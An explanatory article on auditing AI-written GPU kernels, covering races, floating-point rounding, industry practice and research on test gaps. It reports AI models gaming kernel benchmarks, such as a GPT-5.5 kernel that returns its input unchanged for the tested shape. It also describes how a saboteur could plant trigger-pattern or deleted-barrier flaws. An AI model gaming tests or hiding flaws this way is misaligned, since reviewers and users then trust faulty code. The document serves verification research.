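# Can human experts still audit AI-written kernels and compilers?

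## Kernels, compilers, communication code and what an audit is

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, chips that carry out thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on such a chip and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. (An operating system's kernel is a different thing.) Compilers translate the description of a model into kernels, and kernels into machine instructions. Communication libraries move data between chips when a model needs more than one.

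Until about 2024, human specialists and the compilers they wrote produced nearly all of this code. Language models now produce a growing share. The blogger maderix reported in June 2026, in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, that Meta's kernel-writing system KernelEvolve had gone into production that April and had cut kernel development from weeks to hours. According to the same post, NVIDIA's agents worked for seven days on one type of kernel and beat the company's own hand-tuned library by 3.5 percent. These figures are second-hand.

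An error in such code often produces a slightly wrong number without warning, which engineers call a silent error. It seldom causes a crash. If the kernel is used to train a model, the wrong number goes into the model. Auditing the code means examining it independently of whoever or whatever wrote it and deciding whether it does what it should and nothing else.

### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

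The line `y = torch.relu(x @ w + b)` in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building models, multiplies a table of inputs `x` by a table of weights `w`, adds `b`, and replaces every negative result with zero. In its ordinary mode, PyTorch runs these three operations one after the other. For each one, it launches a kernel that somebody wrote in advance, and the kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back there.

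Code that has to run fast is often compiled instead. PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) describes how TorchDynamo hooks into the Python interpreter and records the operations as a graph. AOT Autograd adds the backward pass, the calculations that training needs to adjust the weights. A compiler, TorchInductor, then generates new kernels for the whole graph, so no person writes them. On NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, it builds them with Triton, a Python-like kernel language from OpenAI.

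The compiler turns the graph into kernels through a series of passes, each of which rewrites the program and should leave its meaning unchanged. *Deep Learning Compilers*, a university lecture (Khatchadourian, 2026), describes the usual passes, which drop operations whose results are never used, replace `pow(x, 2)` with `x * x`, and rearrange arrays in memory. The most important is fusion, which combines operations into one kernel. When adding `b` and removing the negatives are fused, the data make one trip through main memory instead of two, and the code routinely runs two to five times faster. The compiler may also search among alternatives, since even multiplying two 1024-by-1024 matrices on a single GPU has tens of thousands of valid implementations. A pass that changes what the program computes causes a miscompile, which is a wrong translation of a correct program.

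On an NVIDIA chip, the code next goes through NVIDIA's own tools, which are part of its CUDA programming platform. Triton emits PTX, which NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes as the instruction set of a virtual processor. Then ptxas translates PTX into the binary for a particular GPU. NVIDIA calls ptxas an assembler but says it works more like a compiler, so it rewrites the code once more as it produces the binary.

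The PTX specification is open, as Rust GPU's *The CUDA Pipeline* notes, but ptxas is a closed program. NVIDIA's compiler manual calls the tools for GPU code proprietary. An unofficial reference, *PTXAS v13.0*, had to reconstruct how the 37.7-megabyte program works by decompiling it.

An application can ship with PTX, with or without finished binaries, and the GPU driver then translates the PTX when the application starts or first uses the code. This allows an application from 2018 to run on a GPU from 2025. But it also means that the machine code may be generated years after a reviewer approved the source, possibly by a driver that did not exist at the time of the review.

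Communication code makes up the rest of the stack. When many chips train one model, each calculates adjustments from its own share of the data, and a library such as NVIDIA's NCCL adds them up across the chips. Engineers call an operation that many chips perform together a collective. On some systems, the network switch does part of the adding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* mentions in an aside that these sums are repeatable on certain chip generations and CUDA versions, and that this information is found in the NCCL project's issue tracker.

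### A parallel sum, and a race

Suppose a kernel has to add up 128 numbers. An ordinary processor would go through them in a loop. A GPU starts 128 threads, each running the same program with its own index. Threads form blocks, and the threads of one block have access to a small, fast memory on the chip, the shared memory. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* teaches synchronization with a sum of this kind, which in outline goes like this:

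```
slot[me] = input[me]     # each thread copies one number to shared memory
barrier                  # no thread goes on until all 128 have arrived
if me == 0:              # thread 0 alone adds up the slots
    total = slot[0] + slot[1] + ... + slot[127]
```

The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and guarantees no order among the warps. Without the barrier, thread 0 may start adding after its own warp has finished copying but before the other three have. It then adds whatever their slots already contained. This is a race condition, which means the result depends on which thread runs first.

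The faulty version is one line shorter than the correct one. It compiles, and it may well give the right answer thousands of times in a row, because the other warps usually finish in time. A test on 32 numbers, which fit in a single warp, might never expose the fault.

The barrier synchronizes only the threads within one block. A sum over millions of numbers uses many blocks, each with its own partial result. One way to combine these results is an atomic add, in which the hardware locks a memory location, adds to it and releases it, so that every contribution counts exactly once. The contributions are added in the order the blocks finish, and that order can change the total because floating-point addition rounds each result.

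### Why two correct kernels can disagree

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, as PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* points out. In the neighborhood of 100,000,000 the values that the format can represent lie 8 apart. The number 100,000,001 is not among them, and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. Hence:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

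Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all very close to zero.

The order of operations is one of several choices that can change a floating-point result. A white paper by NVIDIA compares three ways to compute a dot product, which is the sum of the pairwise products of two lists of numbers. The first is a plain loop. The second uses a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. The third splits the lists in half, computes a dot product for each half and adds the two results. All three comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, but each can give a different answer.

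In a decimal example from the paper, with five-digit arithmetic and x = 1.0008, the fused instruction computes x² − 1 as 0.0016006, while the separate steps give 0.0016000. The true value is 0.00160064. In a binary example from the same paper, the fused instruction returns the exact answer and the separate steps return 0. Both results are correct under the standard.

The same library function can give different results for the same row, depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows that included the same row, and the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The library had divided up the work differently for the larger batch. The entries ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so the products were large and mostly canceled, which magnifies rounding errors. NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries can produce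 sums that are identical on every GPU, but NVIDIA says this increases running time by 20 to 30 percent on large problems.

The output of a fast kernel will often differ in its last digits from that of the reference implementation, the slow and simple version whose output counts as correct, even when neither has a bug. A test therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference it accepts. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding may also let a small bug pass.

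The sum kernel in NVIDIA's guide contains a trap of this sort. In the C++ version, the inputs and output are integers, but the running total is a 32-bit floating-point number. Given 16,777,216, then 1, then 126 zeros, it returns 16,777,216, which is one too low, because the format cannot represent every integer above that value. The Python version keeps the total in 64 bits and returns 16,777,217. Both versions place the barrier correctly, so a reviewer looking for races would approve them. Whether the C++ version has a bug is debatable, since NVIDIA wrote the example to explain barriers and it works for small numbers.

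### Errors, shortcuts and deliberate flaws

That total in the wrong format and a forgotten barrier are both honest errors, made by a writer who meant to get the kernel right. Honest errors occur regardless of what the test checks, and they tend to cluster in known places: the partly filled last block, unusual array shapes and very large values. maderix describes kernel bugs that appear only with particular shapes, batch sizes or hardware revisions. An auditor therefore searches broadly for honest errors, varying the inputs, shapes and chips, and carefully reads the code where they tend to occur.

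A benchmark shortcut, also called reward hacking in the AI literature, is code that scores well by exploiting the test or the timer instead of doing the work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks for language models that write kernels, shows how much room a benchmark can leave for shortcuts. At its launch, it ran each kernel on five sets of random inputs with fixed shapes and accepted results within about 0.01 of the reference.

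A task under those rules might ask for the average of a million random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The correct answer will almost always be within a few thousandths of zero. A kernel that reads no input and returns 0 would therefore run very fast and pass, even if the test drew five thousand sets of inputs instead of five. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the kernel alongside the test and work out what would happen if the inputs, shapes or timing changed.

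A human or model that plants a flaw deliberately puts it where the checks do not reach. For example, a sum kernel could leave out one element whenever the first input matches a particular 32-bit pattern. A test using random bits would hit that pattern about once in four billion tries. To catch such flaws, the auditor has to account for every branch and constant that the task does not require. The auditor also cannot simply trust the tools, because a compiler can insert a flaw that appears in no source file, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson argued in 1984.

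A more careful saboteur would delete the barrier. The code looks the same whether someone forgot the barrier or removed it, so an auditor can find the fault and still not know whether it was deliberate.

### Source, binary, behavior and specification

An auditor can examine four different objects, and a clean result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The source is the easiest to read, because it has names, structure and sometimes comments. But the PyTorch line above has several sources: the Python, the Triton code that the compiler generated from it, and the PTX below that. Khatchadourian lists "the kernel that ran is not the code you wrote" among the field's open problems. Even an auditor who reads the Python flawlessly can't tell from it whether the code was miscompiled further down.

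The chip executes the compiled binary, which includes every change the compilers made. The binary lacks the source code's names and most of its structure, and one program may have many binaries. The sample application in NVIDIA's account of PTX contains three binaries for three types of GPU, plus PTX that the driver will compile into more binaries.

Behavior is what the kernel does when it runs. An auditor can compare its outputs with a reference without seeing any code, and a wrong output will show up whether the fault lies in the kernel, the compiler, the driver or the chip. The comparison covers only the inputs tested, on the machine used for the test, and a kernel with a race condition can pass by luck.

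The specification defines what the kernel should compute, for which inputs, and how accurately. In KernelBench, each task's specification is a short PyTorch program and a set of input shapes that people chose by hand. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab decided that a kernel need only work for those shapes, since specialized kernels can be much faster. A kernel that fails on every other shape is therefore acceptable in KernelBench, but it would have a serious bug in a library meant to handle any shape. If the reference program is wrong, a kernel that matches it is wrong too, and comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

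### What a competent reader has to know

Reading a kernel well takes four kinds of knowledge, and few people have all four. maderix writes that researchers think in layers and loss functions, while kernel engineers think in warps and shared memory, and that the two groups are mostly different people.

The reader needs to know the memory model, the rules for which thread can see which data, and when. Registers belong to one thread, shared memory to a block, and global memory to the whole kernel. On newer NVIDIA chips, blocks can also read one another's shared memory. NVIDIA warns that a block must not finish while another is still reading its shared memory.

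An auditor also has to check the numerics. NVIDIA's white paper describes a fast mode, set by compiler flags, in which division and square root no longer return the nearest possible value and numbers very close to zero become zero. These flags don't have to appear in the kernel's source. The paper adds that the GPU sets no status flag when a calculation overflows, so the auditor has to work out where overflow could occur.

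Hardware limits explain code that otherwise looks mistaken. A programmer who needs a 32-by-32 table in shared memory will often declare it as 32 by 33, which looks like an off-by-one error. Shared memory is divided into 32 banks, and threads that access different items in the same bank must take turns. The spare column spreads those items across different banks.

The reader must also understand the algorithm. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros off its diagonal. Several models generated kernels that ran more than 12 times as fast as PyTorch. The one that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published multiplies each row by a single number instead of doing a full matrix multiplication. This is mathematically equivalent, but a reader who did not know the algebra could not tell the kernel from one that cheats by skipping most of the work.

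## Four views on who must check the code

In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its co-founder Tom Brown told investors in a video that the model Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD's GPUs in three days "with basically no human intervention". The model had ported or written "almost 100% of the kernels" for AMD's MI355X chip. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that Anthropic estimated from its experience with earlier chips that the job would otherwise have taken six to 12 months, and that Brown spoke of dozens of engineers.

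A footnote on the slide limits the three-day claim to prompt processing, for one model, "at a useful level of performance". In this stage, the model reads what the user has sent. It then generates its reply piece by piece, which puts different demands on the chip and usually requires different kernels. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the three days included those kernels, or how the model's speed on AMD's chips compares with its speed on NVIDIA's. Anthropic also counts ported kernels together with new ones, although an auditor can compare a ported kernel with its older version on another chip and may have nothing to compare a new one with.

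Both companies had something to gain from the story. Anthropic was a week away from its share sale. AMD wants customers to believe they can leave CUDA, and it has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to two gigawatts of chips. AMD and NVIDIA are also among seven companies buying $26 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offering price. In the prospectus, Anthropic repeats the claim without a number and credits its engineering teams "leveraging Claude", a more modest account than that of a model working alone for three days.

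Even after subtracting all that, the change is large. In August 2025 AMD's researchers tested a kernel-writing agent called GEAK on 30 kernels that experts had already written. It got 19 of them right, and its versions ran at 0.92 times the experts' speed on average. By July 2026 AMD's Vamsi Boppana claimed that AI-generated kernels sometimes beat "the most manually tuned versions", and Philippe Tillet of OpenAI told an AMD audience that "agents are taking over our jobs, in a sense, as kernel engineers". NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company uses "a ton of AI" to write its kernels.

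These statements concern speed and labor. Tom's Hardware compares Anthropic's accounts of the port by who did the work, how long it took, what it covered and what it replaced, but not by who or what established that the kernels were correct. Engineers have four rough answers to the question of how to check such code: test what it does without reading it, read a short reference version and have a machine compare the fast code with it, have other AI models read it, or insist that a human expert check it. Most companies combine these approaches, but the arguments for them differ, and so do the ways they fail.

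### Test the behavior and leave the code unread

Programmers already run a lot of code that nobody reads. Someone who compiles a line of PyTorch almost never looks at the Triton code that TorchInductor generates from it, and hardly anyone looks at the binary that ptxas then produces. On this view, an AI model that turns the description of an operation into a fast kernel is doing a compiler's job, so its output should not need more scrutiny than a compiler's.

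OpenAI has come close to working this way on Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which runs trained models for users. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory beside it. The software has to decide where every piece of data sits and when it moves, which is tedious and error-prone for a person to program. OpenAI planned from the start to give that work to its models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes a chip with explicit communication and predictable synchronization, designed to make parallel programming tractable for AI.

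The engineers presented their procedure in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference. They begin with a kernel that works but is slow. An AI system then searches for a faster arrangement of the same calculation, and the team validates the result end to end on the chip, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The slow kernel can serve as the reference. In GPT-OSS, one of its openly available models, OpenAI applied the method to attention, which relates each word to the others, and to mixture-of-experts blocks, which send each word to a few specialized subnetworks. The AI-generated versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. OpenAI says this speedup applies to the selected blocks, not to the whole model.

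*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a case in which people did even less. When OpenAI wanted to benchmark DeepSeek R1 on its new Jalapeño chip, it had no kernels for MLA, the memory-saving form of attention in DeepSeek's models. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote them, and nobody from the kernel engineering team intervened. Some Jalapeño kernels are about 3,000 lines long.

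OpenAI uses correctness checks and a custom sanitizer in place of a human reader. A sanitizer monitors a program while it runs and reports faults such as reading memory outside an array. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that the models scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when run on Jalapeño as when run on NVIDIA's chips. A matching score rules out errors that garble most answers, but it is weak evidence against a fault that appears only at one prompt length or only when certain requests share a batch. The performance figures came from OpenAI, although SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in the lab.

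This approach has advantages beyond convenience. A test on the chip covers the compiler and driver as well as the source, and it can be repeated on every new version. On Jalapeño, throughput at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks, so a reviewer's approval of the old code would soon have been out of date. The best placement of data also depends on the chip's layout, as Tom's Hardware points out, so OpenAI may have to optimize the kernels again for each generation.

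The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, though. Thousands of people run the same compiler on many different inputs, and when one of them hits a bug, the fix helps everybody. Its passes also follow rules that an expert can examine once. An AI-written kernel is a new translation with no history of use and no fixed rule behind it, so all confidence in it has to come from tests of that one kernel. A model rewarded for passing tests may also learn benchmark shortcuts, whereas a conventional compiler doesn't learn from the test suite.

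Jalapeño is also a lower-risk place to try the idea. A wrong number in a kernel that serves users spoils only that reply, whereas in training it would stay in the model. Testing is limited by a shortage of chips, since every agent needs one to run its code. Tom's Hardware cites SemiAnalysis's finding that AMD's own developers constantly lack GPUs for this purpose.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, "We didn't replace our engineers; they just became ..." and repeatedly stressed the importance of talented people guiding the models. Shan and colleagues report that early kernel work kept a person in the loop, but that this changed as OpenAI's internal version of Codex improved. OpenAI's practice therefore supports the claim that each kernel may need little human attention, but it doesn't show that a company can manage without anyone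 who understands the code.

### Read a short reference and let a machine compare

Edward Yang, who works on PyTorch, suggests a different division of labor in *PyTorch: a reference language* (July 2026), an essay on the PyTorch website. Today, one PyTorch program often both defines what a model computes and runs in production. Yang expects separate programs to do these jobs. Researchers would keep a version that is easy to understand, a second version built for speed would run in production, and a verifier would show that the two agree. Most kernel authors already do this on a small scale by keeping a plain PyTorch version beside the optimized kernel and comparing the outputs.

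Yang would extend the arrangement to an entire training step. PyTorch normally works out the backward pass by itself, which guarantees correct derivatives but leaves most of the computation where engineers can't easily debug or optimize it. In his recipe, a language model writes both passes out in full. For a single layer, the two versions might look like this:

```
# reference: PyTorch derives the backward pass itself
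y = relu(x @ w + b)

# explicit version, open to further optimization
y  = relu(x @ w + b)
g  = dy * (y > 0)     # dy: how the training error changes with y
dw = x.T @ g          # adjustment for the weights
db = g.sum(0)         # adjustment for b
dx = g @ w.T          # passed back to the previous layer
```

Suppose the language model leaves out `(y > 0)`, which blocks the adjustment wherever relu has returned zero. The value of `y` is still right, so a test that compares only the layer's output will pass. Training will run too, but many of the adjustments to the weights will be wrong. The verifier therefore has to compare `dw`, `db` and `dx` as well.

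Yang offers two ways to build one. The simpler is to run both versions and require every bit of their outputs to match. This removes tolerances, which can hide small errors. But a fast version that adds in a different order will fail even when it is correct, so the test works only where the optimization keeps the order of operations or where someone writes the reference to follow the fast version's order.

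The alternative is to record both programs as graphs of operations and check that the graphs have the same structure. This follows translation validation, in which a tool checks a single compiler run by comparing the program before and after compilation. Unlike a test result, a structural match holds for every input the graphs cover.

Fused kernels complicate this, since one program then has a single operation where the other has three. Yang therefore supplies a plain definition of each fused kernel. If the fast program calls `fused_linear_relu(x, w, b)`, the verifier replaces the call with `relu(x @ w + b)` and the graphs match again. This assumes that the fused kernel matches its definition. If somebody left a barrier out of the kernel, the comparison would still succeed. Checking the code inside the kernel still depends on numerical tests, unless someone uses proof tools that can analyze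 it.

The reference code appeals to auditors because it is short. A plain version of attention takes a handful of lines, and a machine-learning researcher can read them without knowing GPU programming. The reference also changes far less often than the fast code, and researchers have to write it anyway. Yang calls PyTorch "a pretty good executable spec".

His own concern is engineering, however, and he doesn't claim that the recipe suits everyone. He also doesn't go so far as to conclude that people can stop reading at the reference. For that, the verifier and the reference would both have to be right, and the reference would have to cover everything that matters about the kernel, which is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. For example, nothing in `relu(x @ w + b)` rules out a kernel that returns the right numbers but also writes a few bytes into memory that belongs to another user's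 request.

### Let AI models read the code

If few people know the memory model, the numerics, the hardware and the algorithm, perhaps a language model should review the code. It has trained on manuals, papers and source code from all four fields, and it can look up anything its training didn't cover. Tom's Hardware reports that Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of AI software, thinks Claude is better than HIPify, AMD's tool for converting CUDA code, "because it has web search built in". He was talking about writing code, but web search also helps a reviewer check unfamiliar instructions. OpenAI's fast attention kernels suggest that models now have much of the hardware knowledge a reviewer needs. The kernels don't prove it, because a model writing code can try hundreds of versions and keep whichever passes, while a reviewer has to find the fault in the version at hand.

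Patience may matter as much as knowledge in an audit. A model can read all 3,000 lines of a kernel and the PTX the compiler generated from it, then reread both after a small change. It can make one pass looking only for missing barriers and another looking only for overflow. A company could pay human experts to do this for one important kernel, but not for every version that a team of agents produces overnight.

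Engineers can also check an AI reviewer's bug report by experiment. For example, if a model flags a possible race in the sum kernel with the missing barrier, it can add a delay to three of the four warps, run the kernel and show that the total changes. An engineer who has never seen the code can repeat this in a minute. A false alarm uses only a little GPU time, so AI review could be worth having even if the models raise many of them.

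A report of no faults is harder to check than a report of a bug, because there is no experiment to repeat and a thorough search that finds nothing looks much like a superficial one. AI models could well find more bugs than people do, but it would still be unclear whether anyone should release a kernel because a model had found no bugs in it.

Engineers who build kernel-writing agents seem unwilling to let a model's opinion settle whether a kernel works. PyTorch describes a system in which every agent has to check its work against the Triton compiler, a PyTorch reference and actual runs on a GPU, "rather than simulated or LLM-judged results". Ordinary code, written in advance, determines whether a run has succeeded. This doesn't count against using models to look for faults that the tests miss, because the designers were working on how an agent should know that it is making progress.

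### Require an expert's approval

Together AI, which runs openly available models for paying customers, has the firmest rule requiring human review. An engineer must approve each change before it goes into production, however well it does in testing, according to *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026). The rule applies to Together Compiler, launched on November 4, 2026, a set of agents that propose, test and refine kernels in parallel, a process the company calls "continual compilation". The agents may evaluate hundreds of candidates in one run. Based on its own benchmarks, the company claims up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on the MI355X, the chip in Anthropic's story.

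Cross explains the rule by pointing out that a bug at this level can take down a service, though the wording is the journalist's. Silent errors are a better reason to have someone check the code, because they can go unnoticed, while an outage is obvious.

Tests and reference implementations cover only what somebody thought to check. An experienced reader sometimes notices other signs of trouble, such as a branch that the task doesn't need, a running total in a format too small for it, or a kernel that finishes sooner than the chip could have moved the data. KernelBench, from Stanford, also advises people to inspect generated kernels by hand. Human review also helps if the kernel fails six months later in a large training run, because somebody will have to find out why, and that is easier when at least one person once understood the code.

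People who build compilers make a broader version of this case. Modular, a company that makes programming tools for AI chips, says that as AI automates implementation, "design and stewardship become more important". Its co-founder Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, says in the interview *Every Engineer Is a Manager Now* (2026) that compressing one task "puts pressure on all the others". His examples, however, are slow automated testing and missing test cases. He agrees that checking becomes the bottleneck but doesn't say the remedy is for more people to read more code.

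The value of an approval depends on what the approver checks. PyTorch describes a testing scheme for Triton code in which the heaviest tests run whole production workloads and require "explicit metric sign-off from area owners". These owners approve measurements, which they can do without opening a source file. Cross notes that Together AI hasn't published how its engineers conduct their reviews. An engineer who spends a week inside a kernel and one who glances at a page of passing test results would both satisfy the rule as Cross states it. The second engineer adds accountability, and perhaps a sense of when results look too good, but hasn't audited the code.

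Expert review would be hard to fit into a week. At one minute a line, a 3,000-line kernel takes 50 hours to read, and a line may need more than a minute if its correctness depends on what 127 other threads are doing. Together AI advertises better performance within 24 hours of a new model's release. Its kernels may be much shorter than OpenAI's longest, and several engineers could share the work. But if agents keep producing changes overnight, engineers will have to either delay the changes or review them less thoroughly.

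New chips make qualified readers even scarcer. The people who built Jalapeño understand it best, and an outside auditor would have to learn the chip first. Huang told an interviewer that "nobody knows our architecture better than we do", which he meant as a reason to buy from NVIDIA. But this is a problem for anyone who wants an independent audit, because the most competent reviewers of the code are likely to work for the company that sells the chip.

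### The questions that divide them

All four camps run tests, but they disagree about how much a passing result proves. A kernel that takes just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Real kernels take millions of numbers, so a pass always depends on the judgment that the chosen inputs represent the rest. Someone also has to decide how large a difference from the reference is acceptable and, for code that spans thousands of chips, whether a test on eight of them is informative. If careful testing leaves only rare and harmless faults, reading the code adds little and OpenAI's way of working looks sensible.

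Whether anyone can check intent is a separate problem. A kernel can be very fast and return the expected numbers because it exploits the algebra of a diagonal matrix or because it exploits a weak test. Passing the tests makes intent irrelevant only if the tests resemble real use, and someone who plants a flaw will make sure that they don't where the flaw matters. Reading the code reveals more about its purpose than testing does, but not everything, as the deleted barrier shows.

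Yang's arrangement depends on how much of the code mechanical proof can cover. Comparing graphs does not check the code inside each kernel. Stronger tools might check that code too, including its races and rounding, and perhaps even the code that the chip executes. The more these tools cover, the less people have to read. The trusted base, meaning the parts that must be right for the check to be valid, includes whatever the tools can't cover and always includes the verifier itself.

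Independence between the model that writes the code and the one that reviews it matters most to those who would rely on AI reviewers. Suppose a model leaves a serious fault in one kernel out of 100, and a second model misses one such fault in ten. If the second model's misses are unrelated to whatever misled the first, one kernel in 1,000 reaches production with a serious fault. But if both models learned the same wrong idea about how a barrier works, the reviewer may miss every fault of that kind, and the rate could go back to one in 100. The review would then make people more confident in the code without making it more reliable. The same risk arises when a model writes tests for its own kernel, or when two human experts learned from the same manual.

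Finally, a rule that an expert must approve each kernel works only if there are enough experts. How many are needed depends on the questions above, since nobody has to read every kernel if people can tell which ones need review. The supply of experts is also uncertain. Engineers have mostly learned to read kernels by writing them, and if Tillet is right that agents are taking over the writing, it isn't clear how the next group of reviewers will learn.

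## Can tests show that a kernel is correct?

Most benchmarks for AI-written kernels rely on a test like KernelBench's, with a few random inputs of one shape. A kernel passes if every number in its output satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Engineers call this comparison `allclose`, after the PyTorch function that performs it. The allowed error is the sum of the absolute tolerance, `atol`, which is the same for every number, and an allowance from the relative tolerance, `rtol`, which grows with the size of the correct answer. With both tolerances set to 0.01, as in KernelBench at its launch, a kernel may be off by 1.01 when the correct answer is 100. When the correct answer is 0.001, the kernel may be off by 0.01001, about ten times the answer itself.

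An absolute allowance is hard to avoid because, without one, any rounding error would fail the test when the correct answer is exactly zero. The test is quick and catches kernels that are wrong nearly everywhere. Several research groups have rerun accepted kernels under harder conditions to find out what the test misses.

### A kernel that works at width 256 and fails at width 3

Softmax, which attention uses, turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. It takes the exponential of each number and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A Triton kernel handles the row in a block whose width has to be a power of two, so it rounds the width up and puts a stand-in value in the spare slots. In outline:

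```
x = load(row, spare slots = 0.0)    # should be minus infinity
e = exp(x - max(x))
out = e / sum(e)
```

Spare slots filled with minus infinity add nothing to the sum, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, but each slot filled with 0.0 adds something. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so there are no spare slots and the kernel gives the right answer even if it uses 0.0. Testing more inputs of that width therefore can't reveal the bug.

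A row of three numbers needs a block of four. For the row 1, 2, 3, the correct shares are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the faulty kernel returns 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. The last share is off by 0.021, but the test allows only 0.017, so the kernel narrowly fails.

Testing another shape doesn't always reveal the fault. A row of 1,025 numbers needs 2,048 slots, which leaves 1,023 spare. If the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the faulty kernel's outputs are about 37 percent too low. They still pass the test at a tolerance of 0.01, as would a row of zeros, because the correct shares are all below 0.002.

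In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted this fault and eight others in a collection of 24 kernels. The others include a missing square root, a dropped factor of 0.5 and a running total that the kernel overwrites instead of adding to. A fixed-shape check passed all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar's test draws shapes from lists that mix ordinary widths with awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025, and compares the output with a 64-bit reference. It caught all nine and passed the 15 correct kernels. The softmax kernel failed 13 of 30 random cases, six of ten with only awkward shapes, and none of ten with only regular ones.

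A perfect score on planted faults is weak evidence of how many real faults the test would find, and Sarkar doesn't claim otherwise. The comparison with existing benchmarks is also weaker than it looks. Dropping the 0.5 from GELU, a common activation function, doubles every output. Sarkar explains that the benchmark missed this because its tolerance was wider than the error, but a tolerance of 0.01 could hide a doubling only if the outputs were tiny. The softmax case is better evidence because that kernel is correct at the shape the benchmark tests.

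### The same shape with different numbers

Testing a kernel on new shapes won't expose a shortcut that it takes only for the benchmark's shape. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) describes such a kernel, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The task was to apply relu to a 4,096 by 393,216 table of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the input has exactly those dimensions, the kernel returns it unchanged. This gives the right answer because relu changes only negative numbers and the table has none. The kernel scored 374 times PyTorch's speed. It computes relu properly for any other shape, so a test with new shapes would find no errors.

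The group, from Meta and Stanford, therefore kept the shapes and changed the values. Its hidden tests use the original inputs and the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the relu shortcut. Scaling the inputs revealed an unintended error in a GPT-5.5 kernel for group normalization, which rescales sets of numbers using their average and spread. The kernel calculated the spread by subtracting two nearly equal quantities, a method known to lose accuracy. Its error stayed below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

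The group, like KernelBench itself, accepts kernels written for a single shape. A test for a general-purpose library would have to vary both the shapes and the values.

Seven models made five attempts at each of KernelBench's 250 tasks. On 35 tasks (14 percent), at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. The share of faulty kernels may be considerably lower, because a single model's failure was enough to count a task. On 29 of the 35 tasks, or 11.6 percent of all tasks, the hidden tests were the only correction that mattered much. On the other six, a fairer speed comparison also changed the result. GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88 after the corrections, but most of the drop came from timing PyTorch at a faster setting.

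The hidden tests also missed at least four shortcuts. After both corrections, 453 kernels still ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read them, and a manual review of the six kernels that both models flagged confirmed that four used shortcuts. The four transformations are now public, and the group acknowledges that a model could learn to anticipate them.

### Twelve gates and 2,638 accepted kernels

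In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) combined many such checks, which they call gates, into one program and ran it on kernels that another system had already accepted. The table lists all twelve gates, with the number of kernels that failed each and the failure rate among the kernels to which the gate applied.

| What the gate requires | Failed | Rate |
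|---|---|---|
| Right values for random, zero, very large and very small inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Right gradients, which training needs | – | – |
| Right values at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| A reordered sum stays within a calculated rounding limit | 351 | 13.7% |
| Five runs agree byte for byte, and outputs don't share storage | 126 | 4.9% |
| Right values for an input built to expose a bad summing order | 136 | 5.3% |
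| Right values in 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| A 32-bit running total when the inputs have 16 bits | 352 | 13.8% |
| NaN and infinity appear exactly where the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Numbers extremely close to zero are handled like the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
| The output stays on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| The compiled kernel fits the chip's memory and register limits | – | – |

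Floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number") for an undefined operation such as 0/0. The two gates without figures didn't apply, because the kernels had no backward pass to check and came without the compiler's resource data.

The kernels come from Dr. Kernel, an academic system for training language models to write Triton. Its developers published 8,920 examples for fine-tuning an existing model. Shah and Shrestha took the 3,134 that perform certain operations, such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums. They kept those with a recorded speedup and a numerical input to vary, then removed those that failed because of the compiler or the test setup, which left 2,638. The published data don't record whether a kernel was correct, so they treated a recorded speedup as a sign that a kernel had been accepted. This sign is imperfect, because 166 of the 2,638 failed even the standard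 KernelBench test when Shah and Shrestha ran it.

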